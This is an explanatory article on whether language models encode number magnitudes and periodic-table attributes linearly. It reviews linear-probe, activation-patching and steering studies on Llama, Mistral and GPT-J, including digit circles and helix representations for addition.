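# Do language models encode the size of numbers and the properties of chemical elements linearly?

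## Hidden states, linear probes and the attributes of an element

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. When asked for the atomic number of aluminium, a good model outputs 13, but we can't tell from that answer alone how the network stores the fact. It might store 13 as an isolated label for aluminium, or as a quantity between 12 and 14 on a scale that all the elements share. Researchers look for such scales, both for the size of numbers and for the properties of chemical elements, by fitting a linear formula that predicts these values from the network's internal activations. They then check its predictions on items left out of the fitting.

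The predictions are often good. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, recovered the approximate size of numbers with up to ten digits. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, recovered atomic number, group, period and other attributes from Meta's publicly available Llama models. Most of the evidence on elements comes from that one study.

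Researchers disagree about what this success shows. A probe can recover a quantity that the model never uses, or assemble it from simpler facts. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the directions other researchers had read as "correctness" or "safety" follow the model's own probabilities for its answers. They did not test numbers or elements, but the same concern applies to any probe that reads the hidden state at the position where the model is about to answer.

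### From a prompt to a hidden state

One of Lei and Cooper's prompts is "The atomic number of Al is". The model first splits it into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Short common words are usually one token each, so this prompt has about six. Each token gets a starting vector, which is a list of numbers. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reports that this list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. The vectors then pass through the model's layers, of which Llama-3.1-70B has 80.

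Each layer adds two things to each vector. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward network then works on each token separately. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, an earlier preprint of their study, write the step out in full. Without the rescaling it comes to

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{attention} + \text{feedforward}$$

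where $h^{(l)}$ is the vector after layer $l$. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and the sequence of these vectors through the layers is the residual stream.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "Al" can draw on "The atomic number of" but not on "is", while the one at "is" can draw on the whole prompt, which is why Lei and Cooper mostly read the last token. After the final layer, the model multiplies that last hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "13" should score highest. (Llama 3 has a single token for 13; Llama 2 splits it into 1 and 3.) In the late layers, the hidden state at "is" has to contain whatever the model needs to produce "13", so a formula that finds 13 there may be detecting only the token the model is about to output.

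### Six attributes and a two-way order

The discussion below uses six attributes of an element. Atomic number is the number of protons in the nucleus. Atomic mass is the average mass of an atom, in units close to the mass of one proton. Period is the element's row in the periodic table, and group is its column, from 1 to 18. Electronegativity measures how strongly an atom pulls on the electrons it shares in a bond, here on the Pauling scale. Category is the element's family, such as alkali metal.

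| | Sodium (Na) | Magnesium (Mg) | Chlorine (Cl) | Bromine (Br) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number | 11 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Atomic mass | 22.99 | 24.31 | 35.45 | 79.90 |
| Group | 1 | 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Period | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Electronegativity | 0.93 | 1.31 | 3.16 | 2.96 |
| Category | alkali metal | alkaline earth metal | halogen | halogen |

Elements can be ordered by atomic number and grouped by chemical family, which makes them useful for probing language models. Sodium and magnesium have adjacent atomic numbers but belong to different families, while chlorine and bromine are 18 places apart and behave alike. *AI Discovering a Coordinate System of Chemical Elements* (2020) describes the periodic table as an arrangement by atomic number that separates periods from groups. The rectangular layout is a convention. Some tables are spirals, and the same paper cites a 1974 compilation of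 some seven hundred published versions.

Lei and Cooper give more practical reasons for their choice. The attributes have well-defined values, and texts mention elements often enough for a model to have learned them. A drawback of such frequent mention is that even static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words around it, may reflect some of the order. Texts also mention the heavier elements less often, and Llama 7B sometimes got facts about them wrong, so Lei and Cooper used only the first fifty elements.

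The attributes are also far from independent. In the table above, atomic mass is between 2.0 and 2.3 times the atomic number for all four elements, so a formula for one needs only rescaling to approximate the other.

### What a linear probe does

A linear probe is the formula that researchers fit to hidden states, while the model itself stays as it is:

$$\hat{y} = Wh + b$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, $W$ a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ a constant. The prediction $\hat{y}$ is a weighted sum, with no curves, thresholds or products of coordinates. Zhu and colleagues and Gurnee and Tegmark choose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

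$$\sum_i (y_i - Wh_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Gurnee and Tegmark's version omits the constant. The left term is the squared error over the training items. The right term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

The penalty is needed because fifty elements in eleven phrasings give only 550 hidden states for each attribute, and a probe with thousands of weights can match almost any 550 values. Lei and Cooper instead fit their weights by support vector regression, which ignores errors inside a small margin, but the prediction formula is the same.

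A probe this flexible will fit its own training data, so only its performance on other items counts. Zhu and colleagues train on 80 per cent of their number problems and keep 10 per cent for the final test. When there are few items, researchers prefer cross-validation. Lei and Cooper split the data into five parts, fit the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. Neither procedure removes every risk from a sample of fifty elements. A control task, which trains the same probe on arbitrary labels, gives some idea of how much the probe can memorise.

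The usual score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. A high R² is easy to over-read. Suppose a probe missed the atomic number of every one of the first fifty elements by exactly two. It would name the wrong element fifty times out of fifty and still score 0.98, because an error of two is small beside a range of fifty.

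The probes described so far are regression probes, which return a number. A classification probe uses one row of weights per class to compute a score for each class, then returns the label with the highest score. With two classes, one row is enough, and a logistic function turns the weighted sum into a probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits this kind of probe to whole sentences, again with a penalty on the weights.

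Group and period can be probed by regression or classification, and the two can disagree. If the hidden states for groups 12, 13 and 14 lie in the right order but overlap, regression does well and classification does poorly. Classification does well if each group forms a tight cluster, but if the clusters are in no particular order, regression depends on whether some combination of weights happens to fit them. Regression also imposes a scale that only partly matches the chemistry. Neon, in group 18, comes immediately before sodium, in group 1, in atomic number, but a regression probe for group has to put them at opposite ends of the scale.

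### Three meanings of "linear"

A claim that a model encodes atomic number "linearly" can mean at least three things:

- **Readout.** A weighted sum of the hidden state recovers the value on new items. "Linearly decodable" means this and nothing more.
- **Even spacing.** Equal differences in value correspond to equal distances between hidden states, as on a ruler.
- **Use.** The model computes with a single direction, so that moving the hidden state along it changes the output as a change in the value would.

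Readout can hold without the other two, as an example with six elements shows. A hypothetical model stores only three yes-or-no facts about each element, written as 1 or 0: whether it is in period 3, whether it is in group 13, and whether it is in group 17. It stores no atomic numbers.

| Element | Atomic number | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 3 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Boron | 5 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Fluorine | 9 | (0, 0, 1) |
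| Sodium | 11 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Aluminium | 13 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Chlorine | 17 | (1, 0, 1) |

If we leave out aluminium and fit a probe without a penalty to the other five elements, lithium fixes $b$ at 3 and the remaining four fix the weights at 8, 2 and 6. The probe then predicts 8 + 2 + 3 = 13 for aluminium, which is its atomic number.

The distances between elements are not proportional to the differences in their atomic numbers. Lithium and boron differ by two in atomic number and are a distance of 1 apart. Fluorine and sodium also differ by two but are 1.41 apart, while sodium and chlorine differ by six and are only 1 apart.

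The model also doesn't have to use the probe's direction in its own computation. Suppose its later layers use a look-up that rounds each coordinate of the hidden state to yes or no, then maps "period 3, group 13" to the output "13". If we move aluminium's hidden state along the probe's weights until the probe reads 14, no coordinate changes by more than 0.08, and the look-up still outputs 13. In this toy model, atomic number exists as a quantity only in the probe.

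Gurnee and Tegmark raised the same problem for geography. Their probes recovered the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2 models, but a probe could also estimate latitude fairly well from a model that stored only each place's country, by adding up country labels weighted by each country's latitude. They therefore tested their probes on whole countries left out of training. The toy model fails the equivalent test badly. When all of period 3 is missing from training, even a slight penalty gives the period coordinate a weight of zero, and the probe predicts 3, 5 and 9 for sodium, aluminium and chlorine, whose atomic numbers are 11, 13 and 17.

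The real probes got worse but still did much better than random guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark scored each place by the share of places whose predictions fell nearer to its true location than its own prediction did, so lower scores are better. In the largest model, the average rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out of the probe's training data. Random guessing would score 0.5. Country labels alone can't easily explain this result, though Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of labels with other boundaries might.

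Real models can also hold readable information that they don't use. Zhu and colleagues could read a number's value at later tokens in the prompt, but overwriting the hidden states at all the non-number tokens except the last barely changed the model's sum.

### The linear representation hypothesis

These experiments are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the phrase to a 1976 psychology paper, which hypothesized that people hold numerical samples along an imaginary number line. The phrase only recently became common in machine learning. They counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

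A strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent all their features linearly, and a weak version holds that they represent some features linearly. Counterexamples to the strong version have accumulated. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, as Lee and colleagues complain, because any feature that isn't represented linearly can be treated as one the hypothesis never covered.

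Lee and colleagues list the periodic table among the counterexamples because Lei and Cooper report that the elements form a spiral in Llama's hidden states. Lei and Cooper also use linear probes to read atomic number from the same family of models. Both results can hold, just as the height of a step on a spiral staircase is a linear function of its position in space even though the steps do not lie along one straight line. The spiral is therefore evidence against a one-dimensional representation of the elements, but not against linear readout of atomic number.

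Several theorists have tried to separate the meanings of "linear", and they draw the distinctions differently. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three phenomena that the word covers: simple probes can read concepts, adding a direction can steer outputs, and hidden states are sums of such directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that the third does not guarantee the first. If a model stores a large number of features as a sum of directions, with at most $k$ of them active at once, the number of dimensions it needs grows roughly in proportion to $k$ when any decoding method is allowed, and roughly in proportion to $k^2$ when the decoder has to be linear.

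Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a probe's weights and a step between two hidden states are different kinds of object, even if a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we double the toy model's period coordinate and have the next layer halve it, no output changes, but the step from lithium to sodium grows from 1 to 2 and the probe's weight on that coordinate falls from 8 to 4. So a direction that works well for reading a value is not necessarily the right direction for changing it.

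Lee and colleagues propose making each claim specific enough to be proved wrong. It should give the model, layer, feature, data and tolerated error, and state whether it concerns how a representation forms or how it is used. For example, "Llamas encode the periodic table linearly" is too broad, but "A linear probe on layer 40 of Llama-3.1-70B predicts the atomic number of the first fifty elements with an R² above 0.9" would meet the standard, although it concerns only readout.

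## Reading the size of a number inside an addition problem

Addition is a convenient test of both readout and use because researchers know the two numbers that determine the answer. Zhu and colleagues based their whole study on addition. This early study, first posted in 2024, tested models released in 2023, and later work disputes parts of it.

### The questions and the probes

Every prompt is a question such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?". The two numbers, *a* and *b*, always have the same number of digits, from 2 to 10, and each length has 1,000 questions. Zhu and colleagues sampled from a list of all possible pairs for numbers of up to four digits and drew both numbers at random for longer ones, so every number of a given length is about equally likely.

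They ran the questions through LLaMA-2-7B and saved the hidden states at every token and layer. The model splits numbers into single digits, so they probed for *a* and *b* at each number's last digit, where the hidden state can first reflect the whole number. At the last token of the prompt, they probed for the answer the model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. They trained a separate ridge probe on 7,200 questions for each layer and quantity.

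The probes predict log₂ of the number, because raw values between 10 and almost ten billion would make the regression unstable. On this scale 64 is 6, 128 is 7, and each further step of 1 is another doubling. If a weighted sum recovers log₂ of a number, then moving a fixed distance along the probe's direction multiplies the predicted number by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Zhu and colleagues' claim that language models encode numbers linearly therefore means that a logarithm can be read out linearly, and it leaves open how the numbers are spaced. Later papers sometimes miss this. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, cites the study as finding that linear targets suited the probes better than logarithmic ones, but all the probes that Zhu and colleagues describe predict a logarithm.

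R² on the test questions was very high at every layer. So was the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions and true values lie on one rising straight line. Both dropped slightly in the late layers. Subtraction problems gave similar curves. Zhu and colleagues also measured the share of predictions within 1 per cent of the true number, which is a stricter score. This share was highest in the middle layers but stayed below half at every layer.

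In plots of the predictions, those from layer 0, the first after the starting vectors, form horizontal lines because numbers of the same length get nearly the same prediction. At layer 10 the predictions lie close to the true values, and at layer 30 they scatter again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens and then refines it, losing some information along the way.

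### How much the digit count explains

A probe that mostly tracks length was bound to have a very high R² on these questions, as a short calculation shows.

We can write any number as $x = u \times 10^{d-1}$, where $d$ is its digit count and $u$ lies between 1 and 10. For 475, $d$ is 3 and $u$ is 4.75. Then

$$\log_{10} x = (d-1) + \log_{10} u$$

The digit count and $u$ are independent in this dataset, so the variance of the left side is the sum of two parts. The nine equally common lengths contribute

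$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \frac{9^2 - 1}{12} \approx 6.67$$

and a $u$ spread evenly between 1 and 10 contributes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log_{10} u) \approx 0.065$$

A predictor that knows the digit count and nothing else accounts for all of the first part and none of the second:

$$R^2 = \frac{6.67}{6.67 + 0.065} \approx 0.99$$

Using log₂ multiplies both variances by about 11 and leaves R² unchanged. A predictor that uses only a number's length would be useless for arithmetic, because its best guess is about 475 for every three-digit number, which is typically off by a factor of 1.8. The lengths of *a* and *b* alone predict the logarithm of the correct sum even better, with an R² of about 0.996, because adding two random numbers of equal length evens out some of the variation.

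Anything a probe recovers beyond the length can therefore raise R² by at most 0.01. The table gives the scores of three hypothetical predictors on numbers drawn this way. The typical error is the root mean square error in log₂, which is also converted to an error in the number itself.

| What the predictor knows | Typical error in log₂ | Typical error in the number | R² | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
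| Digit count | 0.85 | factor of 1.8 | 0.990 | about 1% |
| Digit count and first digit | 0.13 | 9% | 0.9998 | about 11% |
| Digit count and first two digits | 0.013 | 1% | 0.999998 | over 80% |

Even at their best layer, the real probes do worse on the 1 per cent score than the last row. Errors of this size are hard to see on a graph. An error of 0.1 in log₂ changes the number by about 7 per cent, since $2^{0.1} \approx 1.07$, but it moves a point by only a third of a millimetre on a plot ten centimetres wide that covers all nine lengths. Zhu and colleagues call the layer 10 probe "near-perfect", which fits how such a plot looks, but a probe can look near-perfect there and still be too inaccurate for addition.

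Scoring the probe separately on numbers of each length would remove the problem. A probe with a typical error of 0.5 in log₂ scores 0.997 on the whole dataset but only about 0.65 on numbers of a single length.

But the hidden states contain more than the digit count, as a control by Zhu and colleagues shows. For each question, they generated a third random number with as many digits as *a* and *b*, left it out of the prompt, and trained probes to predict it. These probes could learn only the number's length. Once the model had processed *a* or *b*, the probes for that number had consistently lower errors than the control probes. Before *b* appeared in the prompt, the probes for *b* did about as well as the control, as expected if the model had information only about *b*'s likely length at that point.

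They also ran a test in which length hardly matters, because all the values probed at one position have the same length. Using only the eight-digit questions, they probed at each digit for the value so far, which for 12345678 is 12 at the second token and 123 at the third. R² and the mean squared error stayed stable from token to token, so the models do encode some information about the magnitude of the value so far. Even here, a probe using only the first digit would reach an R² of about 0.98.

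Cacioli measured the contribution of digit count differently, using the distances between the hidden states of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Differences in log-magnitude accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variance in these distances, and differences in digit count for 8 to 15 per cent. Cacioli tested other models on a much narrower range of numbers, so the percentages don't carry over to LLaMA-2, but they make it unlikely that hidden states encode only the digit count of a number and not its size.

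### Whether the probe or the model is imprecise

In the eight-digit test, the share of predictions within 1 per cent fell sharply as the number got longer. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares this decline to a logarithmic code, which has finer resolution for small numbers. The comparison is doubtful because a logarithmic code with equal noise everywhere has the same *relative* error for large and small numbers. A margin of 1 per cent is also relative, so the share should have stayed level. A likelier cause may be that the leading digits, which determine a number's value to within about 1 per cent, are several tokens back by the eighth token.

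Zhu and colleagues leave open two explanations for the low precision. The model may store numbers only roughly, or it may store them precisely in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. To test the second, they trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 intermediate units, on the same hidden states. It did not clearly outperform the linear probe, so they concluded that the encoding is linear or close to it.

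That test is weaker than it looks, because a small general-purpose network trained on a few thousand questions may fail to find a regular but complicated pattern. Its failure only rules out patterns that such a network would easily learn. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, attribute such failures to the probe. They built sine and cosine waves into their own probe, and for most of the models they tried, it identified the exact integer almost every time, including integers it had not seen in training. Linear regression did worse on the same vectors.

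But Kadlčík and colleagues read a different kind of vector, the starting vectors of models that have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. LLaMA-2 has no such tokens, so it has to assemble a number from its digits over several layers. Kadlčík and colleagues showed that linear regression can miss precise information about a number, but not that it did so in LLaMA-2's hidden states.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to this case by probing hidden states in three-digit arithmetic. Linear probes recovered the model's output poorly, but other kinds of probes recovered it with high accuracy in the deeper layers. A linear probe gets much less help from the digit count in three-digit problems, so the poor result is roughly what we would expect from the calculation above. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since accuracy is a stricter measure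 than R².

How well a probe reads *a* and *b* also depends on its position. Zhu and colleagues found the two numbers harder to read at the last token of the prompt than at other tokens, and they suggest that the model no longer keeps its inputs once it has computed the answer. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) shows that a probe can miss information that is still present. At the last token, a standard probe read the final digit of a number in the question with an accuracy of only 0.12 to 0.27, where guessing gives 0.1. A probe trained on sets of prompts that differed only in that digit read it with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models. The standard probe missed the digit because its training data varied too much.

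The same paper warns that a probe that seems to read a computed value may be reading the inputs that determine it, since everything the researchers varied in a prompt left a trace at the last token, even an irrelevant number or a colour word. In an addition problem, a probe that combined the digit count with rough readings of *a* and *b* would predict log₂ of the sum very well, even if the hidden state contained no sum.

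Rough values can still be useful. When Zhu and colleagues added the probed values of *a* and *b*, the totals were almost never exact, but they stayed close to the correct sum on the logarithmic scale. The models' own answers were sometimes far off, and their accuracy dropped steeply at six digits, most of all for the two LLaMA-2 models.

### Swapping the digits of one number for another's

Zhu and colleagues changed the hidden states of Mistral-7B during a run to find out what the model uses. Mistral-7B had scored better than LLaMA-2 both at addition and in the probing. They used only four-digit questions, most of which the model answers correctly.

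Their first method, activation patching, takes three runs. The model first answers the original question, with output $o$. It then answers the same question with 9999 in place of *a*, with output $o'$, and the researchers save its hidden states. In the third run the model gets the original question again, but at one layer and one token the researchers overwrite the hidden state with the saved one. If the output is now $o^*$, the effect of the patch is

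$$E = \frac{|o^* - o|}{|o' - o|}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the answer, and an effect of 1 means the answer changed as much as it would have if *a* had been 9999. The table shows the effects of patches at layer 8 on the answer to 5678 + 1234.

| Digit tokens of 5678 overwritten | Model's answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 0 |
| First (5 to 9) | 10912 | +4,000 |
| Second (6 to 9) | 7212 | +300 |
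| Third (7 to 9) | 6932 | +20 |
| Fourth (8 to 9) | 6913 | +1 |
| All four | 11233 | +4,321 |

Each patch changes the answer by exactly what the new digit is worth in its place, and the four separate changes add up to the effect of patching all four tokens.

The patch at the fourth digit is the most informative. By the last token of 9999, the model has processed the whole number, and a probe can read a value near 9999 from the hidden state there. If the model took the size of *a* from that hidden state, pasting it into the other run should have moved the answer towards 11233, but the answer rose by only 1. At layer 8, then, the calculation seems to take only a digit from this token, and the running total that the probe can read has no visible effect. Zhu and colleagues explain this by saying that each position builds up its value from scratch. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations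 in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) goes further, arguing that models represent numbers digit by digit instead of as values.

Zhu and colleagues report that, across many questions, earlier digits have larger effects, as place value alone would predict. In the example, the first digit accounts for 4,000 of the 4,321, an effect of 0.93, and the last accounts for 1, an effect of 0.0002. The only exception they noticed was that patching the last digit in early layers had a larger effect than expected, which they could not explain.

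The patches also show that somewhere between layers 14 and 20, the model moves the information needed for the answer from the digit tokens to the last token of the prompt, where it will write the answer. Before layer 14, overwriting the digit tokens changed the answer a great deal, while overwriting the last token changed it very little. After layer 20, these effects were reversed.

### Pushing the answer upwards

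The second method tests the probe's own direction. Zhu and colleagues took the probe for the answer at the last token, scaled its weights $W$ to length 1, and added twice the resulting vector to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + 2\,\frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

This intervention raises the probe's reading. It was applied to six consecutive layers at once and repeated for every token of the answer as the model produced it. It counted as a success if it made the model's answer larger. With layers 14 to 19, it succeeded in 73 per cent of 1,000 questions.

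The same push failed in earlier and later layers. Mistral-7B correctly answers 2936 + 3519 with 6455. Pushing in layers 14 to 19, where the patches had shown information moving to the last token, changed the answer to 12515. Pushing in layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish, and pushing in layers 25 to 30 changed nothing.

As a baseline for the 73 per cent success rate, Zhu and colleagues used a null intervention, which adds a vector of the same length but in the direction of the hidden state itself, so the hidden state gets longer without changing direction. This succeeded far less often, but it is an easy baseline to beat because each layer of Mistral-7B rescales a hidden state to a standard size before working on it, which undoes most of the change in length.

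Adding a random vector of the same length would be a harder comparison, because it does disturb the hidden state. If the disturbance only garbled the calculation, so that the model gave the sum of some other pair of four-digit numbers, the new answer would be larger than the old one about half the time. The 73 per cent should then be compared with about 50 per cent, which makes the gap much less impressive.

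Cacioli did compare a probe's direction for log-magnitude with ten random directions. He pushed hidden states along each direction on prompts about which of two quantities was larger. In early layers the probe's direction had 4.1 times the effect of the random ones, but in later layers only 1.2 times. These figures don't refute the result for addition, because his task was comparison and his direction represented the size of an input instead of the answer. But they show that a direction taken from a well-fitting probe can have barely more effect than an arbitrary one.

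A better argument for Zhu and colleagues is that the intervention also works in reverse. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it and counted smaller answers as successes, the success rates followed a similar pattern across the layers. Garbling alone would not explain why the answers tend to rise when the vector is added and fall when it is subtracted. The probe's direction in the middle layers does seem related to the size of the answer.

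Counting any larger answer as a success is a weak test, because both 6456 and 12515 pass when the original answer is 6455. If the model used this direction as a scale, a push that raised the probe's reading by a chosen amount should raise the answer by a corresponding amount. Zhu and colleagues tested this by applying the shift along $W$ calculated to move the probe's reading from the original value to a chosen new one. The shift changes the probe's reading by construction, but the model still gave its original answer. They suspect that a straight shift takes the hidden state out of the region that the model's later layers can process, and that the state would have to be rotated instead, but they had not found a way to set an exact value.

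## Digits, circles and logarithmic spacing in number representations

The rotation that Zhu and colleagues had in mind would be the right edit if the model arranged the digits 0 to 9 in a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Several studies have found circles of this kind, while others have found a scale on which large numbers lie closer together than small ones. Neither arrangement is an evenly spaced number line, and the two aren't obviously compatible.

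### Wrong answers that miss by one digit

If a model stored numbers as points on a line and added them there, small errors should be more common than large ones, because noise would usually move the total only a little. Levy and Geva tested this on Llama 3 8B with 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the units digit. In their example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o made the same kind of error on longer sums.

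Llama 3 8B also had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It chose correctly for 94 per cent of the pairs that differed in the units, 97 per cent in the tens and 92 per cent in the hundreds. On a noisy number line, by contrast, 121 and 122 should be harder to tell apart than 121 and 821.

Such errors could also arise when the model produces its answer, however it stores the numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined the mistakes of GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. When it got the sum of two numbers wrong but still answered with a number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common in sums that needed a carry, so forgetting to carry probably does not explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest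 that the errors come from the model's final scores, which rise and fall with a period of ten across the possible answers, so that when 45 gets a high score, 35 and 55 do too.

### A circle for each digit

To look at storage directly, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, and saved the hidden state at the last token. They trained a separate probe for each decimal place to predict where its digit lies on a circle:

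$$\mathrm{circle}_b(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the digit and $b$ the base. In base 10 each step is 36 degrees, so 5 lies opposite 0, and 9 is next to 0. The probe is a matrix $P$ with two rows, chosen to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert P h_i - \mathrm{circle}_b(t_i) \rVert^2$$

over 1,800 training numbers. For a new number, the angle of the point $Ph$ gives the digit:

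$$\hat{t} = \frac{b}{2\pi}\,\mathrm{angle}(Ph)$$

Levy and Geva repeated this in other bases and counted a number as correct only if the probes got all its digits right. The table shows the share correct among the 200 numbers kept out of training. The averages cover layer 3 and above.

| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
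| 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The failure in base 9 is a useful control. A number below 2,000 has at most four digits in both base 9 and base 10, so a probe that merely memorised its training numbers should do about equally well in each. The success in base 10 is more informative for Llama than for Mistral, because Mistral splits numbers into single digits, while Llama has one token for 375 and nothing in that token marks it as a 3, a 7 and a 5.

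In base 2,000 the whole number is a single "digit", so the last row shows whether a probe can read the value from one circle. Levy and Geva take the probe's failure as evidence that the models represent digits instead of values. But this probe has to be much more precise than one that reads a base-10 digit. Ten digits on a circle are 36 degrees apart, so a probe can be off by almost 18 degrees and still round to the right one. With 2,000 numbers on a circle, the margin is 0.09 degrees. A probe with a typical error of 5 degrees would read almost every digit correctly but miss the whole number by about 28. The result therefore rules out a precise value on one circle, but not an approximate one.

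These circular probes are linear in the sense of readout, because $Ph$ is two weighted sums of the hidden state and only the conversion to an angle is nonlinear. Their success doesn't prove that the digits lie on a circle. A probe could also succeed if the model stored each digit as ten yes-or-no facts, by sending "the tens digit is 3" to the point at 108 degrees, "the tens digit is 4" to the point at 144 degrees, and so on.

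Principal component analysis (PCA) gives better evidence for circles. It finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, without being fitted to a target. Levy and Geva averaged Llama's hidden states at layer 5 over all numbers with the same tens digit. The ten averages formed a circular pattern when plotted on the two main directions.

A digit-by-digit code also doesn't stop a linear probe from reading the value, because the value is itself a weighted sum of the digits:

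$$375 = 100 \times 3 + 10 \times 7 + 5$$

A linear probe could read every number from 0 to 999 perfectly if the model stored each digit as yes-or-no facts, such as "the tens digit is 4". If the model stored only one circle per digit, the best linear probe would reach an R² of about 0.63, because a circle puts 9 next to 0.

The digit probes transferred to number words without retraining. Their accuracy on "zero" to "fifty" peaked at 68.6 per cent at layer 14 of Llama 3 8B.

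### Turning a digit by half a circle

If Llama uses these circles to identify digits, rotating a digit should change the model's answer. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and edited the number's hidden state at layer 3. They flipped the signs of the two components that one digit's probe uses. This rotates the digit by 180 degrees, which adds 5 to it and drops any carry. Rotating the tens digit of 375 should therefore produce 325.

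The model gave exactly the intended number in 15 per cent of cases when the hundreds digit was edited, 10 per cent for the tens and 15 per cent for the units. About half of the answers were close, for example with the edited digit off by one. A linear edit towards a chosen value, modelled on Zhu and colleagues' method, produced that value less than 1 per cent of the time. Substituting a random number token would do so 0.1 per cent of the time.

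A harder baseline than either of these is an edit that scrambles one digit and leaves the others alone. It would hit the exact target about 10 per cent of the time and come within one step of it about 30 per cent of the time. The experiment's exact hits are barely above 10 per cent, but its hits within one step are well above 30 per cent. Overall, the experiment gives fairly good evidence that the model handles the digits separately, and weaker evidence that it reads each one as an angle.

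Levy and Geva also had to make the reversed components 19 times as large, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that the model may represent the number in several ways at once, and that the edited representation has to outweigh the others.

### A helix that adds by turning

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for cycles in GPT-J's representations of whole numbers instead of separate digits. They ran the model on numbers up to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into regular cycles, to the hidden states after the first layer. Cycles of length 2, 5 and 10 stood out. Values along the main direction found by PCA also rise roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99, and over the longer range they jump at 100.

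They combined the two patterns in a helix. As the number grows, the hidden state moves along a line and at the same time turns around several circles:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \text{ with a cosine and a sine for each of } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

$B(a)$ has nine entries, and $C$ is a matrix of fitted weights that turns them into a full hidden state. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because we write numbers in base 10. For 17, the formula gives

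$$B(17) = [17,\ -1,\ 0,\ -0.81,\ 0.59,\ -0.31,\ -0.95,\ 0.48,\ 0.88]$$

The first entry is the linear part. The next two put 17 at 180 degrees on the circle of period 2, the same position as every other odd number. The remaining entries give its positions on the other three circles.

On such circles, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. The table shows this for 17 + 28.

| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 28 | Total | Position of the sum |
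|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 1 (odd) |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 61.2° | 100.8° | 162° | 45 |

The answer is 45, and no step involves carrying a digit. In principle the last row is enough, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own research, suggests that the small circles make up for the imprecision of the large one. For instance, the circle of period 2 separates 17 from 16 and 18. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already described a similar arrangement, in which long cycles approximate the size of the answer and short ones determine properties such as whether it is even. The linear part is also useful because it distinguishes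 numbers such as 45 and 145, which have the same position on all four circles.

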